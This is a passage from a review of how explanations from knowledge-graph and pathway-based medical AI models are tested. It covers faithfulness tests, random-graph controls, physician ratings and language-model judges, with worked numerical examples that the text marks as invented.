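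Researchers disagree about how much such tests can show. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes the sceptical position in its title, but a paper it cites argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. An explanation may list considerations that influenced the answer but omit another that also did, which makes it incomplete but not invented. The omission still matters to a doctor if the missing influence was decisive.

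*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model can be complete and correct even though its stated reasoning did not cause its answer. Checking the medical content therefore can't show whether the stated reasoning produced the answer, even when that reasoning cites a path from a knowledge graph.

### Does a graph still help the strongest models?

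The four studies of language models with graphs don't show whether a graph would help today's best models. DR.KNOWS used T5 and GPT-3.5, and Wang and colleagues trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. KPI was compared with general models such as Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but without giving them its graph. NEURON used its language model only to write the text. All of these models are far weaker than the best ones today, so a gain from the graph may have come from facts that stronger models already know.

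The three models that Afolabi and colleagues tested got 86–92% of exam questions right without a knowledge graph, so a graph now has little room to improve exam scores. Looking up information is still useful for details that models recall poorly. In the entity-linking tests, for example, lists of candidate concepts almost eliminated non-existent SNOMED CT codes.

Structured knowledge may also help when the right decision depends on a local protocol. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes a language model that decides whether a message about a mother or baby needs urgent attention. The model caught 56.5% of emergencies when given a plain list of danger signs, and 83.7% when the developers replaced the list with structured rules that spelled out their clinicians' decision tree. F1 rose less, from 0.61 to 0.69, which implies that a larger share of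 the alarms were false. According to the paper, the model without the rules relied on its training data instead of following the local protocol. Another version, which lets staff audit its decisions, caught 81.0% of emergencies with an F1 of 0.70, so the team found no measurable loss from making the system auditable.

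## Testing whether the explanation reflects the model

A path in a knowledge graph can look convincing even if it didn't affect a drug's score, and a language model's written reasons may be unrelated to how it reached its answer. Researchers can check for both problems without asking a doctor, by changing the model's input and recording how its output changes.

### Keeping, removing and disturbing

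Let f(x) be the model's output for the whole input x, and let e be the part of the input that the explanation names. Two differences measure how much that part matters:

keep gap = f(x) − f(e alone)

remove gap = f(x) − f(x without e)

In an invented example, a model gives a patient a sepsis risk of 0.80, and the explanation names the mixed acid-base disorder (276.4) and acute kidney failure (584.9). With only these two codes in the record, the model gives 0.75, so the keep gap is 0.05 and the two codes are almost enough to produce the prediction. When only these two are removed from the full record, it gives 0.35, so the remove gap is 0.45 and the prediction depends on them. If removing two other codes at random also lowered the risk by 0.45, the named codes would matter no more to the prediction than the random ones.

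An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. For the earlier patient with pneumonia and an infected wound, an explanation that names only the pneumonia passes the keep test but fails the remove test, because either infection is enough to predict sepsis. If a model raises the risk only when three codes are all present, an explanation that names one of them passes the remove test but fails the keep test, because removing that code changes the prediction but the code alone is not enough. The keep test is also easy to pass with a long explanation, since one that names the whole record has a keep gap of zero.

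Both tests can give the model inputs unlike its training data. If a record has only two codes left or contains an empty visit, the output may change because the record is unusual rather than because of what is missing.

Doctor XAI's fidelity scores answer a different question, because a decision tree can agree with the model and still name the wrong code.

The third test measures stability. Researchers change the input slightly, produce the explanation again and compare the importance weights before (w) and after (w′):

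stability = correlation between w and w′

Suppose three links have weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and after a small change they have weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 (again invented). The correlation between the two sets is 0.97. If the change had reversed the weights to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the correlation would be −1. The test is fair only if the prediction stays almost the same, because an explanation should change when what the model relies on changes. A high score alone proves little, since a program that displayed the same path for every patient would be perfectly stable.

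Tekkesinoglu and Pudas (2024), in *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, tested explanations from a model that sorts people into normal cognition, mild impairment and Alzheimer's disease. The model uses a graph in which each node holds one person's data and the links join similar people. The explanations stayed stable under small changes in the input for links with a weight above 0.80, so the result gives less assurance about explanations that rest on weaker similarities.

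### TxGNN's link-removal test

Huang and colleagues applied all three tests to TxGNN. Using GraphMask's importance scores, the team compared the model's AUPRC with different sets of links:

| Links the model could use | Share of the graph | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.890 |
| Importance above 0.5 | 14.9% | 0.886 |
| Importance below 0.5 | 85.1% | 0.628 |

The keep test (second row) is weaker evidence than the remove test (third row) because the team trained GraphMask to close links while holding the predictions steady. A small loss mainly confirms that this training worked. In the remove test, the model kept more than five times as many links and still did much worse, so the links GraphMask discarded can't replace the ones it retained.

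The team also added and removed the top-ranked links in varying proportions, and both changes affected performance. GraphMask gave more stable weights than three other explanation methods when the team randomly changed the graph.

These results are averaged over many predictions and support the retained links as a set. The set contains more than half a million links, while the first zolpidem path for Kleefstra syndrome has four. AUPRC summarises the ranking of all test pairs, so it could stay near 0.89 even if the retained links explained one particular pair poorly. A test of links also can't show how much TxGNN relied on information from similar diseases.

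To test the zolpidem path itself, the team could delete its four links, rerun the model and check whether the score of 0.917 falls. For comparison, they could then do the same with other four-link paths between the same drug and disease. Suppose the score fell to 0.915 without the displayed path and to between 0.913 and 0.916 without each of the others (invented numbers). The displayed path would then be no more important than the others, even though all four of its links belong to a set that passes the test.

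### Scrambling the graph

A model can depend on a link without using its medical meaning. The link between a gene and a disease might, for instance, help the model mainly by marking the disease as well studied. A randomised-graph control tests for this by replacing the true graph with a scrambled one. Two differences separate what the facts contribute from what any graph would contribute:

content effect = score with the true graph − score with the scrambled graph

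structure effect = score with the scrambled graph − score with no graph

Researchers can scramble the graph after training to see whether the model responds to the graph's content. They can also train a new model on the scrambled graph to see whether the true facts give an advantage.

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, scrambled the graph after training. They worked outside medicine, on questions that need everyday or elementary scientific knowledge. Their models combined BERT, a language model from 2018, with ConceptNet, a knowledge graph of everyday facts. The models also gave paths attention weights, which developers offer as explanations. The table shows the accuracy of one of them, MHGRN, on two sets of questions:

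| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (text model only) | 53.4% | 62.0% |
| True graph | 57.2% | 68.0% |
| Labels swapped between links | 53.4% | 67.3% |
| Links moved to the wrong concepts | 52.2% | 67.0% |
| All but ten links deleted | 51.0% | 67.6% |
| Labels replaced by a program trained to preserve accuracy | 55.5% | 67.7% |

On OpenBookQA, the graph seemed to add six points, but deleting nearly all of it lowered the score by only 0.4 points, so the model can't have gained those six points by looking up facts during the test. On CommonsenseQA, ordinary scrambling of the graph removed the whole gain, so the model depended on the graph's content.

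Raman and colleagues put most weight on the last row. Their program searched for wrong labels that would do little harm to the model's performance, and the model kept more than half of the gain on CommonsenseQA. This shows that a graph can be nonsense to people and still work for the model. Because the program was looking for such a graph, the result doesn't show that meaning is generally irrelevant to the model's answers. In one question, someone chose not to print cards because he wanted to be more personal. The true graph linked "print" to "handwritten" as its antonym. The altered graph changed the link to "print" does not desire "handwritten", and the model still answered correctly.

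The same paper tests music and film recommenders. For one film recommender, swapping the labels between links left the AUC at 97.46 out of 100, while deleting almost all the links lowered it to 90.22. That system used the links but not their labels. If a medical model behaved the same way, it would not distinguish "treats" from "causes as a side effect", although a doctor reading the path would take them as opposites.

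### Pathway networks with random wiring

P-NET still lacked a comparison with a sparse network wired at random. Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, ran the missing control on P-NET and 14 other networks built from pathway databases. They replaced the connections with random ones, kept the number of connections per node, and trained each version 20 times on different splits of the data. Four of the results, all AUC:

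| Network | Task | Pathway wiring | Random wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | Metastatic or primary prostate cancer | 0.899 | 0.887–0.896 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| PathGNN | Long or short survival | 0.693 | 0.687 |
| DeepKEGG | Cancer recurrence | 0.892 | 0.897 |

P-NET has a range because the team scrambled the gene–pathway links, the links between pathways, or both. Of the 15 networks, none did significantly better with the true pathways, and three did significantly better with random ones, though by small margins. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the versions are equal, since P-NET's results varied by about 0.02 between runs, which could hide a small advantage. *Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects* reports the same pattern for the genetics of inflammatory bowel disease, where wiring from KEGG, another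 pathway database, did no better than random wiring with the same number of connections.

Some studies appear to disagree. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, a review, cites a drug-response model that got worse when its developers removed the biological mask, the table used to delete connections missing from the database. But removing the mask also adds many connections, so the comparison can't show whether the model had benefited from the biology or from the sparsity.

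Caranzano and colleagues then checked the explanations. Of the 100 inputs that DeepKEGG ranked highest, 21 were known to be tumour-related when the network used the true pathways, and 20 when it used random ones. In PINNet, known Alzheimer's genes stood out with both true and random pathways. The data alone were apparently enough to find these genes, so finding them is not evidence that the pathway nodes represent the pathways they are named after. In a randomly wired network, a node labelled "cell cycle checkpoints" collects signals from arbitrary genes, but an importance method would still give it a score.

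### Importance that comes from the wiring

The importance scores of pathway nodes can also change when a network is retrained. In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) retrained P-NET 50 times with different random starting weights. Accuracy hardly changed, but the importance of many nodes did. In each of the last two layers, the node ranked highest in the published network usually came second.

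They then trained the network on data from which it could learn nothing about cancer. In one control, they shuffled the labels "primary" and "metastatic" among the patients, so predictions on new patients were no better than chance. The importance scores were still similar in size to the real ones and correlated with them at 0.48. In another control, every input predicted the label perfectly, so any difference between nodes had to come from the wiring. Some nodes again scored far higher than others. Scores from both controls were reproducible from run to run, so a stable ranking may reflect only the network's fixed wiring.

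The team corrected for this by subtracting the shuffled-label scores from the real ones. *AR* and *MDM4* kept a positive score, while *TP53* fell below zero. *TP53*'s high rank in P-NET is therefore not evidence that it matters in prostate cancer, though it may still be relevant. The correction also made the explanations more specific to each type of cancer. When the team trained P-NET on four types, the raw scores for different cancers correlated at 0.55–0.83, and the corrected scores at −0.02 to 0.47.

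Allemailem, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *Pathway-Masked Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks Yield an Interpretable Transcriptomic Score*, handled the same problem in a colorectal cancer model by comparing each gene only with genes in a similar number of pathways:

z = (S − μ) / σ

Each gene's score is z = (S − μ)/σ, where S is the gene's total influence, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for comparable genes. In an invented example, a gene in 300 pathways has an influence of 30, where similar genes average 28 with a standard deviation of 4, so its z is 0.5. A gene in four pathways with an influence of 6, where similar genes average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, has a z of 3 and ranks higher. Without the correction, the list filled up with parts of the cell's protein-disposal machinery. Allemailem and colleagues also warn against checking a ranking against lists of known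 cancer genes. Researchers have studied those genes heavily and recorded many links for them, so a ranking that merely favours well-connected genes will match such a list.

### The same test on clinical ontologies

Studies of disease hierarchies often compare a model only with a version that has no hierarchy. *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* reports modest gains in predicting readmission from such a comparison. *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (2026) reports that adding each disease's ICD path to its name raised the share of a patient's next diagnoses among the top 30 predictions from 38.97% to 39.73%. A wrong path would also have made the text longer and more varied, so the comparison can't show that the gain came from the path being correct.

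Two studies do include a random control. In GRAM, Choi and colleagues found that random ancestors removed the gain on uncommon diagnoses, which is good evidence that the content of the hierarchy mattered. Lin, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *KAT-GNN*, used SNOMED CT to predict coronary artery disease in 53,567 patients in Taiwan. Their model builds a graph of each patient's visits and diagnoses, and the team added links between the 3% of diagnosis pairs that it rated closest in SNOMED CT. For the control, it added as many links at random. These are averages over 30 runs:

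| Links added between diagnoses | AUC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7564 | 0.3070 |
| Random | 0.7594 | 0.3202 |
| From SNOMED CT | 0.7649 | 0.3244 |

The content effect is 0.0055 in AUC and the structure effect is 0.0030, so the ontology accounts for about two-thirds of a small gain. Random links, however, account for about three-quarters of the gain in AUPRC. Lin and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from meaningful relations and not from having more links, but their AUPRC figures only partly support that. They also chose 3% because it worked best for the ontology's links, which gives those links an advantage over the random ones. Adding either kind of link to the graph of laboratory results lowered AUPRC, and random links lowered it more.

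The published formula also leaves some doubt about which diagnoses the team joined. It measures the depth of the most specific concept that covers both diagnoses, and treats the diagnoses as close if that depth is small. If the team counted depth from the top of SNOMED CT, a small depth would mean that the diagnoses share only a very general category, so the formula would join unrelated diseases. Counting from the bottom would avoid this.

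There is less evidence for language models that receive paths in a prompt. Gao and colleagues tested DR.KNOWS with and without paths, as Wang and colleagues did with their trained models. A scrambled control would give the model paths from another patient's note. If its diagnoses improved as much as with the correct paths, the benefit would come from something like the extra medical vocabulary. If they got worse, the model would be using the paths, and errors in the paths would affect its diagnoses too. The experiment with false hints on exam questions suggests that strong models can be misled this way, although those hints, unlike paths, stated an answer outright.

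### Replies to the random-graph results

A graph may help only when data are scarce, because a model with plenty of examples can learn the relations for itself. GRAM's results fit this idea. Its gains were largest for uncommon diagnoses, and Choi and colleagues also report a 3% higher AUC than a plain network's for heart failure with about a tenth of the training data. Results from pathway networks fit less well. P-NET had data from only 1,013 tumours, yet random wiring did about as well. Gaps in pathway databases may explain some of these failures, since KEGG covered only a third of the genes in the bowel disease study.

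Another reply is that scrambling can leave useful structure in place. When Caranzano and colleagues scrambled the connections, they kept the number per node, and a network with few connections is less likely to memorise its training data. They therefore also varied the share of deleted connections from 60% to 99%. The share that the pathways imposed never performed significantly better than the best alternative, and it performed significantly worse for two of the five networks tested.

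The second reply is a reason to keep using sparse networks, but it doesn't support path explanations, because scrambling destroys the facts that make up a path. If the model is just as accurate without those facts, its accuracy gives no reason to read the path as medical reasoning. The path may still accurately describe how signals moved through the network, as it would if the network's labels were nonsense.

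### How to read a pass or a failure

| Test | What a pass supports | What a failure supports |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The named parts are enough, or nearly enough, for the prediction | The explanation leaves out something the model needs |
| Remove | The model needs at least some of the named parts | The model can manage without them, perhaps because other parts carry the same information |
| Stability | Small changes in the input don't decide what the explanation contains | One explanation on its own is unreliable, provided the prediction hardly changed |
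| Scramble the graph after training | The trained model depends on something that scrambling destroyed | The graph's facts have little effect on accuracy, so its paths are doubtful as reasons |
| Train again on a scrambled graph | The true facts help the model to predict | Accuracy is no evidence that the nodes and links mean what their names say |

A path could pass all five tests and still be medically unsound. If TxGNN relied on albumin when it recommended tretinoin for Ehlers–Danlos syndrome, removing that link would lower the score. The path would then correctly show what the model used, even though albumin is a poor reason to recommend the drug.

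## Asking experts to judge the explanations

Tests on a model cannot reveal that albumin is a poor reason to recommend tretinoin, because recognizing this requires knowing what albumin does. Researchers have therefore asked physicians to rate explanations, choose between two versions, or think aloud, and have compared physicians' reasons with the system's. All these designs measure plausibility, but some are much easier to pass than others.

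### Marks out of five

Zhao and colleagues used the simplest design to evaluate KPI, which predicts a disease from a patient's own description of the symptoms. They picked 60 cases at random from the six disease groups, and four licensed physicians scored each explanation from 0 to 5 on three scales. The averages were 4.3 for medical soundness (whether the text describes the disease and the diagnostic reasoning correctly), 4.1 for fit with the patient's own account, and 4.2 for clarity.

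The physicians marked no other explanations, so it is hard to tell whether 4.3 is a good result. A short paragraph from a medical encyclopaedia might have scored as well. An average can also hide serious failures. If 80% of the explanations had received a 5 and the other 20% a 1, the average would still be 4.2. Zhao and colleagues do not report the spread of the marks or how closely the four physicians agreed.

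The paper's example shows that such marks can miss a conflict between two diagnoses. For the patient with a cough and sore throat, KPI predicted pneumonia, and its explanation was that fever, cough, sore throat and phlegm fit that diagnosis. Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted a common cold, and its explanation was that a stuffy nose, cough, sore throat and fever are typical of a cold. Both explanations list the patient's symptoms correctly and are easy to follow, so a physician could give both good marks.

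Some of the 60 explanations were probably for wrong diagnoses. KPI ranked the right disease first for 68–93% of patients, depending on the group. If the 60 cases were typical and spread evenly over the groups, it got about ten of them wrong. The paper gives only one average mark for all cases, so readers can't tell whether explanations of wrong predictions got lower marks.

### A questionnaire about diagnostic safety

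Gao and colleagues asked more specific questions about DR.KNOWS and included a comparison. They adapted the Safer Dx Instrument, a questionnaire for finding diagnostic errors in medical care. Their version covers whether the language model understood the note, reasoned correctly, recalled false or irrelevant facts, left a diagnosis unsupported, or drew conclusions that the note doesn't state, which they call abstraction.

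Two medical professionals answered these questions about ChatGPT's explanations for 92 notes, once for the version that received knowledge-graph paths and once for the version that didn't. They had the note and the correct diagnoses in front of them. Two senior physicians had first trained them on example cases, and they began only when their answers agreed well enough with each other's and with the trainers'. The table shows how many of the 92 explanations had each property:

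| Property of the explanation | With paths | Without paths | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 51 (55%) | 46 (50%) | below 0.001 |
| A diagnosis left out or unsupported | 15 (16%) | 9 (10%) | 0.16 |
| Conclusions beyond what the note states | 71 (77%) | 81 (88%) | 0.03 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the paths had no effect. The first P value can't come from the counts beside it. Even if the paths corrected five faulty explanations and spoiled none, P would be about 0.06 (2 × 0.5⁵), the probability that five changes would all go in the same direction by chance. The evaluators rated reasoning from 1 to 5, and the published value probably comes from comparing these ratings. That would mean the paths improved many explanations a little but moved only five more of them into the "correct" group.

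The increase in omissions was not significant, but 92 notes are too few to rule out a real increase of that size. Gao and colleagues favour a harmless explanation for the drop in abstraction, which is that a model given the paths needs to infer less. The evaluators also rated the abstraction more effective when the model had the paths.

Gao and colleagues describe the explanations as strongly aligned with correct clinical reasoning, but the evaluators accepted the reasoning in only 55% of them. This result isn't comparable with KPI's marks, which look far better, because KPI's physicians gave their overall impression of a text of under 50 words, while these evaluators looked for particular faults in an explanation with the correct diagnoses beside it.

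### Choosing between two explanations

People often find it easier to say which of two texts is better than to give each a mark. Wang and colleagues used such comparisons to evaluate the small Llama model that they had trained on reasons written with the help of PrimeKG. A professor of medicine judged 65 cases and a student on a combined medical and research degree judged 50, comparing the trained model's explanations with those of the same model before training. They didn't know which version had written which text.

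The judges preferred the trained model in 111 of 115 cases for clarity (96.5%), in 109 for its choice of evidence (94.8%) and in 113 for medical correctness (98.3%).

These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the trained model was compared with a weak one. The untrained model's predictions were right 47% of the time, against 85% for the trained model. The judges could see what had happened to the patient, and one of the criteria for correctness was consistency with that outcome, so a wrong prediction counted directly against the explanation. If the 115 cases were typical, about half of the untrained model's explanations argued for an outcome the judge knew to be false, compared with about one in seven of the trained model's.

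The preference also can't be credited to the knowledge graph, because a model could have learned everything the judges praised from the training texts alone. The judges praised the trained model for putting evidence in order of time, choosing meaningful risk factors and avoiding unsupported leaps. They called the untrained model "trigger-happy" because it predicted disease from weak signs. GPT-4o wrote the training texts by following a long prompt that covered these same points. The instructions were to prefer signs of lasting illness to passing ones, to treat risk factors as minor evidence, and to predict "No" for acute conditions such as shock unless the record showed that they were continuing.

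Wang and colleagues did not show the judges any explanations from the version they had trained without the graph. A comparison with that version would have shown whether the paths improve the reasoning or whether good instructions are enough.

### How far two judges agree

When two people judge the same cases, some of their agreement comes from chance, especially if both usually give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

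κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave answers at random, keeping their own overall rate of each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two judges each say "yes" half the time, pₑ is 0.5, and agreement on 85% of cases gives a kappa of 0.7. Gao and colleagues required their evaluators to reach this level.

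Kappa behaves very differently when one answer dominates. Suppose two judges compare explanations A and B for 100 patients (invented numbers):

| | Judge 2 prefers A | Judge 2 prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 prefers A | 91 | 4 |
| Judge 1 prefers B | 4 | 1 |

Two judges each prefer A in 95 of 100 cases, and they agree on 92. By chance they would both choose A in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of cases and both choose B in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so the expected agreement, pₑ, is 0.905. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. It is low despite the 92% agreement because almost all of that agreement follows from the judges' shared preference for A. In the nine cases where at least one of them prefers B, they agree only once.

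This matters for the comparison by Wang and colleagues, in which both judges assessed a random 55 of the cases. The paper prints the symbols κ_clar, κ_cov and κ_corr where it should give the kappa values for the three criteria. Because the preferences were so lopsided, those values could have been almost anything. Suppose each judge preferred the untrained model in two of the 55 cases. Kappa is 1 if they chose the same two cases, but −0.04 if they chose different ones, even though they then agreed on 51 of the 55. Readers would learn more from a table of counts like the one above than from kappa alone.

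Even if kappa were low, both judges would still favour the trained model in nearly every case. But they would disagree about which few cases were the exceptions, so nobody could use those cases to learn when the explanations are bad.

### Comparing the system's reasons with an expert's own

Experts who read a finished explanation may persuade themselves that it is right. To avoid this, researchers can ask experts for their reasons before showing them the system's. Chanda and colleagues did this in the first phase of a study of their melanoma system with 116 clinicians. Participants diagnosed images without help, chose their reasons from the system's list of signs, and marked where on the lesion they saw each sign.

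The team measured agreement with the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

overlap = 2 × signs chosen by both / (signs chosen by one + signs chosen by the other)

If a clinician chooses two signs (grey patterns and black dots at the edge) and the system chooses three (grey patterns, thick branched lines and white lines), they share one sign. The overlap is 2 × 1 / (2 + 3), or 0.4.

| Comparison | Average overlap |
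|---|---|
| System and clinician, both diagnosing melanoma | 0.46 |
| System and clinician, both diagnosing a nevus | 0.23 |
| System and clinician, all images | 0.27 |
| Two clinicians looking at the same image | 0.28 |

The last two rows show the main result, that the system's reasons overlapped with a clinician's about as much as two clinicians' reasons overlapped with each other. The overlap was small in both cases, with a median close to zero, so about half the comparisons had almost no reasons in common. Chanda and colleagues call the alignment strong, which is true relative to how much clinicians agree with each other. But clinicians who look at the same mole often name different signs, so matching their level of agreement is an easy test for the system.

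The overall figure also mixes agreement about reasons with agreement about the diagnosis. Melanoma and nevus have separate lists of signs, so a clinician and a system that disagree about the diagnosis can hardly share a reason. The clinician and the system agreed on the diagnosis in 871 of the 1,089 comparisons, and the published averages imply an overlap in reasons close to zero in the other 218. Clinicians probably often disagreed with each other about the diagnosis too, because unaided participants were right only 66% of the time. The fairest comparison would use only pairs with the same diagnosis.

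The study also compared the image regions that most affected the system's output with those the clinicians had marked. The overlap was 0.48, against 0.39 for an ordinary network. This is expected, because training had penalised the system for relying on areas outside the regions that dermatologists outlined.

When clinicians and the system agreed on the diagnosis, clinicians trusted the system slightly more if its reasons resembled the ones they had given earlier (correlation 0.087). The correlation disappeared when the team used trust scores from the phase in which clinicians saw the diagnosis without reasons, so seeing the reasons probably produced it.

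### Listening to experts think

A mark out of five doesn't show whether the person who gave it understood the explanation. Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023) looked for misunderstandings directly in *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, a study with oncologists. In a think-aloud study, participants say whatever crosses their mind as they use something, and the researcher avoids leading questions. The oncologists practised on everyday decisions, such as which shoes to wear that morning, so that they would report their thoughts rather than analyse them afterwards.

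The system estimates the risk that early-stage lung cancer will return. It came from CLARIFY, a European project on the long-term care of cancer patients. The team turned the records of 1,348 patients into a knowledge graph and trained a model on it. To explain a prediction for a new patient, the system showed two or three earlier patients who had influenced it, with their characteristics side by side. Ten oncologists from the Madrid hospital that led the clinical side of the project took part in the evaluation. They first saw only a risk score of 61% for a simple case, then the explanation, then a more complex case.

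Most of the ten participants weren't satisfied with the score alone. "Only knowing the 61% is not enough," one said. But adding the explanation left seven of the ten confused or misled, and only three understood that the other patients on the screen were examples. Some thought the system had calculated the risk from only those two or three people. Others thought the table just repeated what was already in the patient's record.

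Several objections were medical. One oncologist rejected the comparison in the complex case because the two patients had received different treatments and surgery. Another found the categories too broad to use, and said that "cardiopathy", or heart disease, was "just like saying nothing" because it could mean a serious illness or a harmless, well-controlled rhythm problem. The same problem arises whenever a program chooses a general concept from an ontology, because the label is correct but too broad for the doctor to act on.

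The oncologists had little basis for judging whether to believe the score because the screen did not show the model's accuracy, which was 68% on 200 patients outside the training data. Anjara and colleagues note that doctors are used to seeing confidence intervals and similar figures.

This small study tested one unusual kind of explanation at one hospital, which showed similar patients and no path through the graph. It used two static screens, and each session took less than 20 minutes. It doesn't show how many oncologists would be confused by a different display. But participants in the DrugExplorer study also misread explanations, which in that case were paths, by mistaking thick lines for strong biological relations. Ratings would probably have missed both problems, because people can be satisfied with an explanation they have misunderstood.

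Interviews can also reveal what clinicians want. Chari (2024), in *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems*, built a dashboard that predicts the risk of chronic kidney disease in people with type 2 diabetes. It uses the patient's data and an American diabetes care guideline to answer questions about the prediction. Chari showed it to a panel of clinicians and sorted their comments into four themes: the clinical value of the explanations, pointers to possible action, links to the patient's own data, and links to outside medical knowledge.

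The last two themes suggest that clinicians want a link between a patient's record and general knowledge, which an ontology can provide. But the researchers walked the panel through the dashboard, which makes favourable comments more likely than in a think-aloud session. The themes also cover only what clinicians care about. Chari tested separately whether the answers were right, with 71 questions about diseases in the main test and 12 more that experts had validated.

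### Few experts, and often none

Only eight people judged the explanations of KPI, DR.KNOWS and the Llama model trained with PrimeKG: four physicians, two medical professionals, a professor and a student. Many other systems, including Doctor XAI in its original paper, had no expert judge.

Dermatology has more studies but the same gap. Chanda and colleagues cite a 2022 review that found 29 studies of explainable AI for dermoscopic images, but they knew of only one earlier large study in which medical professionals had used such explanations. Its participants mostly ignored the explanations.

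One likely reason some teams skip expert evaluation is the work it takes. Gao and colleagues had to write guidelines, train their evaluators and check how well the evaluators agreed before collecting any results, and even then they could evaluate only 92 notes. A team with a new prediction model can calculate its AUC in minutes.

### Language models as judges

Some teams now give the job to a language model. *NEURON* reports a "human-aligned" score of 0.807 for its written explanations of heart-failure predictions, against 0.558 for SHAP values listed as text. The name suggests that people gave these scores, but they came from gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters. The team chose a different model from the one that wrote the explanations so that it wouldn't be marking its own work. The score is the average of four parts:

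| What the judge scored, from 0 to 1 | SHAP values as text | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Sensemaking | 0.270 | 0.793 |

The language model judge rated the prose explanations and the lists of numbers almost equally faithful. About half of the difference in their average scores comes from sensemaking, which the team defined partly as building a narrative that interprets the findings. A list of numbers can't do that, so the definition almost guarantees the prose a higher score. The finding shows only that a language model prefers prose to a list. Doctors may share that preference, but it doesn't show that the prose is medically better.

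The team ran the comparison 30 times on the same patient's data, and the written explanation changed between runs. The repetitions therefore measure how much the writing and marking vary, not how well the system works for different patients. The SHAP text used slightly different values in each run, which may have lowered its score for faithfulness.

A simpler check gave a less favorable result. A program compared the medical claims in the written explanations with published thresholds, such as the blood pressure below which a patient is in danger. It gave 1 for agreement, 0.6 for partial agreement, 0.5 for a neutral mention and 0 for a contradiction. The average was 0.683, which is closer to neutral than to full agreement. The judge's plausibility score of 0.852 is on a different scale, and its meaning is less clear.

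Language models could become useful judges, and today's best ones have far more medical knowledge than gpt-oss. To show that a model can stand in for clinicians, researchers would have clinicians score a sample of the same explanations, including some with deliberate mistakes, and compare their scores with the model's. The NEURON team plans to survey clinicians next and acknowledges that its scores may depend on the choice of judge.

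### Do high marks measure the graph or the model?

All these methods have a problem that better statistics won't fix. Experts may approve an explanation because they recognise the textbook knowledge in the graph, even if the explanation doesn't describe how the model works.

KPI is a clear example, because a separate language model, GLM-4 Flash, writes the explanation after KPI has made its prediction. The medical facts that earn marks for soundness come from the graph, the symptoms that earn marks for fit come from the patient's message, and the clear sentences come from GLM-4 Flash. The prediction model contributes little beyond the name of the disease, so a random choice between pneumonia and a cold could have led to much the same text and marks.

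The marks still partly measure whether the diagnosis can be defended from what the patient said. If KPI had predicted diabetes for a patient with a cough and a sore throat, even a good writer would have struggled to justify the diagnosis, and the marks for fit would have dropped. But a physician could judge whether the diagnosis is defensible without reading any explanation.

Readers also tend to assume connections that an explanation doesn't show. Chanda and colleagues describe how this happens with heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that mattered to the model. If dermatologists find a real sign of melanoma in the coloured area, they will assume that the model used that sign, although the model may have reacted to something else there. Readers can easily make the same mistake with a path through a knowledge graph.

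Researchers could separate the contributions of the graph and the model's own workings by having experts mark three sets of texts for the same predictions, without knowing which is which. One set would come from the full system, one from a writer that receives only the graph and the predicted disease, and one from a writer that receives only the predicted disease. If the average marks were 4.3, 4.3 and 3.6 respectively (invented numbers), the graph would have raised the average by 0.7, and the model's own workings would have added nothing that the experts could detect. None of the studies in this section made this comparison.

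### Do familiar reasons help doctors catch errors?

Defenders of these explanations can accept all this and still find them useful, because a doctor can reject a bad reason only if it is given in terms the doctor knows. Nobody could object to the 32 Node2Vec numbers in NEURON's model, because none of them has a medical meaning. The oncologist could reject the comparison between two lung cancer patients because the screen listed their treatments. The doctors could spot the false rule about asthma and pneumonia only because they could read it.

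Anjara and colleagues quote Ghassemi and colleagues, who argue that current explanation techniques can describe roughly how a system behaves in general, but are unreliable or superficial for decisions about individual patients. Anjara and colleagues reply that a simple explanation of one prediction can still give intuitive support, even though it leaves out the complex mathematics.

Which side is right depends on whether explanations look worse when predictions are wrong. Doctors could see that the asthma rule was wrong because they were reading the rule itself. A language model told to justify a diagnosis, as in KPI, may be least helpful when the diagnosis is wrong, which is when the doctor most needs a warning.

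To settle this for a given system, researchers can show doctors a mix of right and wrong predictions, with and without explanations, and count how often they accept each kind. Suppose that without explanations doctors accept 80% of the right predictions and 60% of the wrong ones (invented numbers). If explanations raise these figures to 90% and 70%, they have made the doctors more trusting but no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. If the figures become 80% and 40%, the explanations have helped the doctors catch errors.

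The melanoma study tested explanations built on an ontology. When the system was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63% of the time if they saw only its diagnosis and 67.9% if they also saw its reasons. The difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 percentage points less agreement to 10.9 points more. At best, the familiar reasons helped clinicians reject very few additional errors.

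## What the explanations do to clinicians' decisions

To measure how an explanation affects decisions, researchers have clinicians make the same kind of decision with and without it and compare the results. Ratings don't show this effect, because a doctor can praise an explanation but ignore it, or dislike it but follow it.

### Weight of advice

When the decision is a number, such as a patient's risk of a heart attack, researchers can measure how far advice moves it. The clinician makes a first estimate, sees the system's advice and then makes a final estimate:

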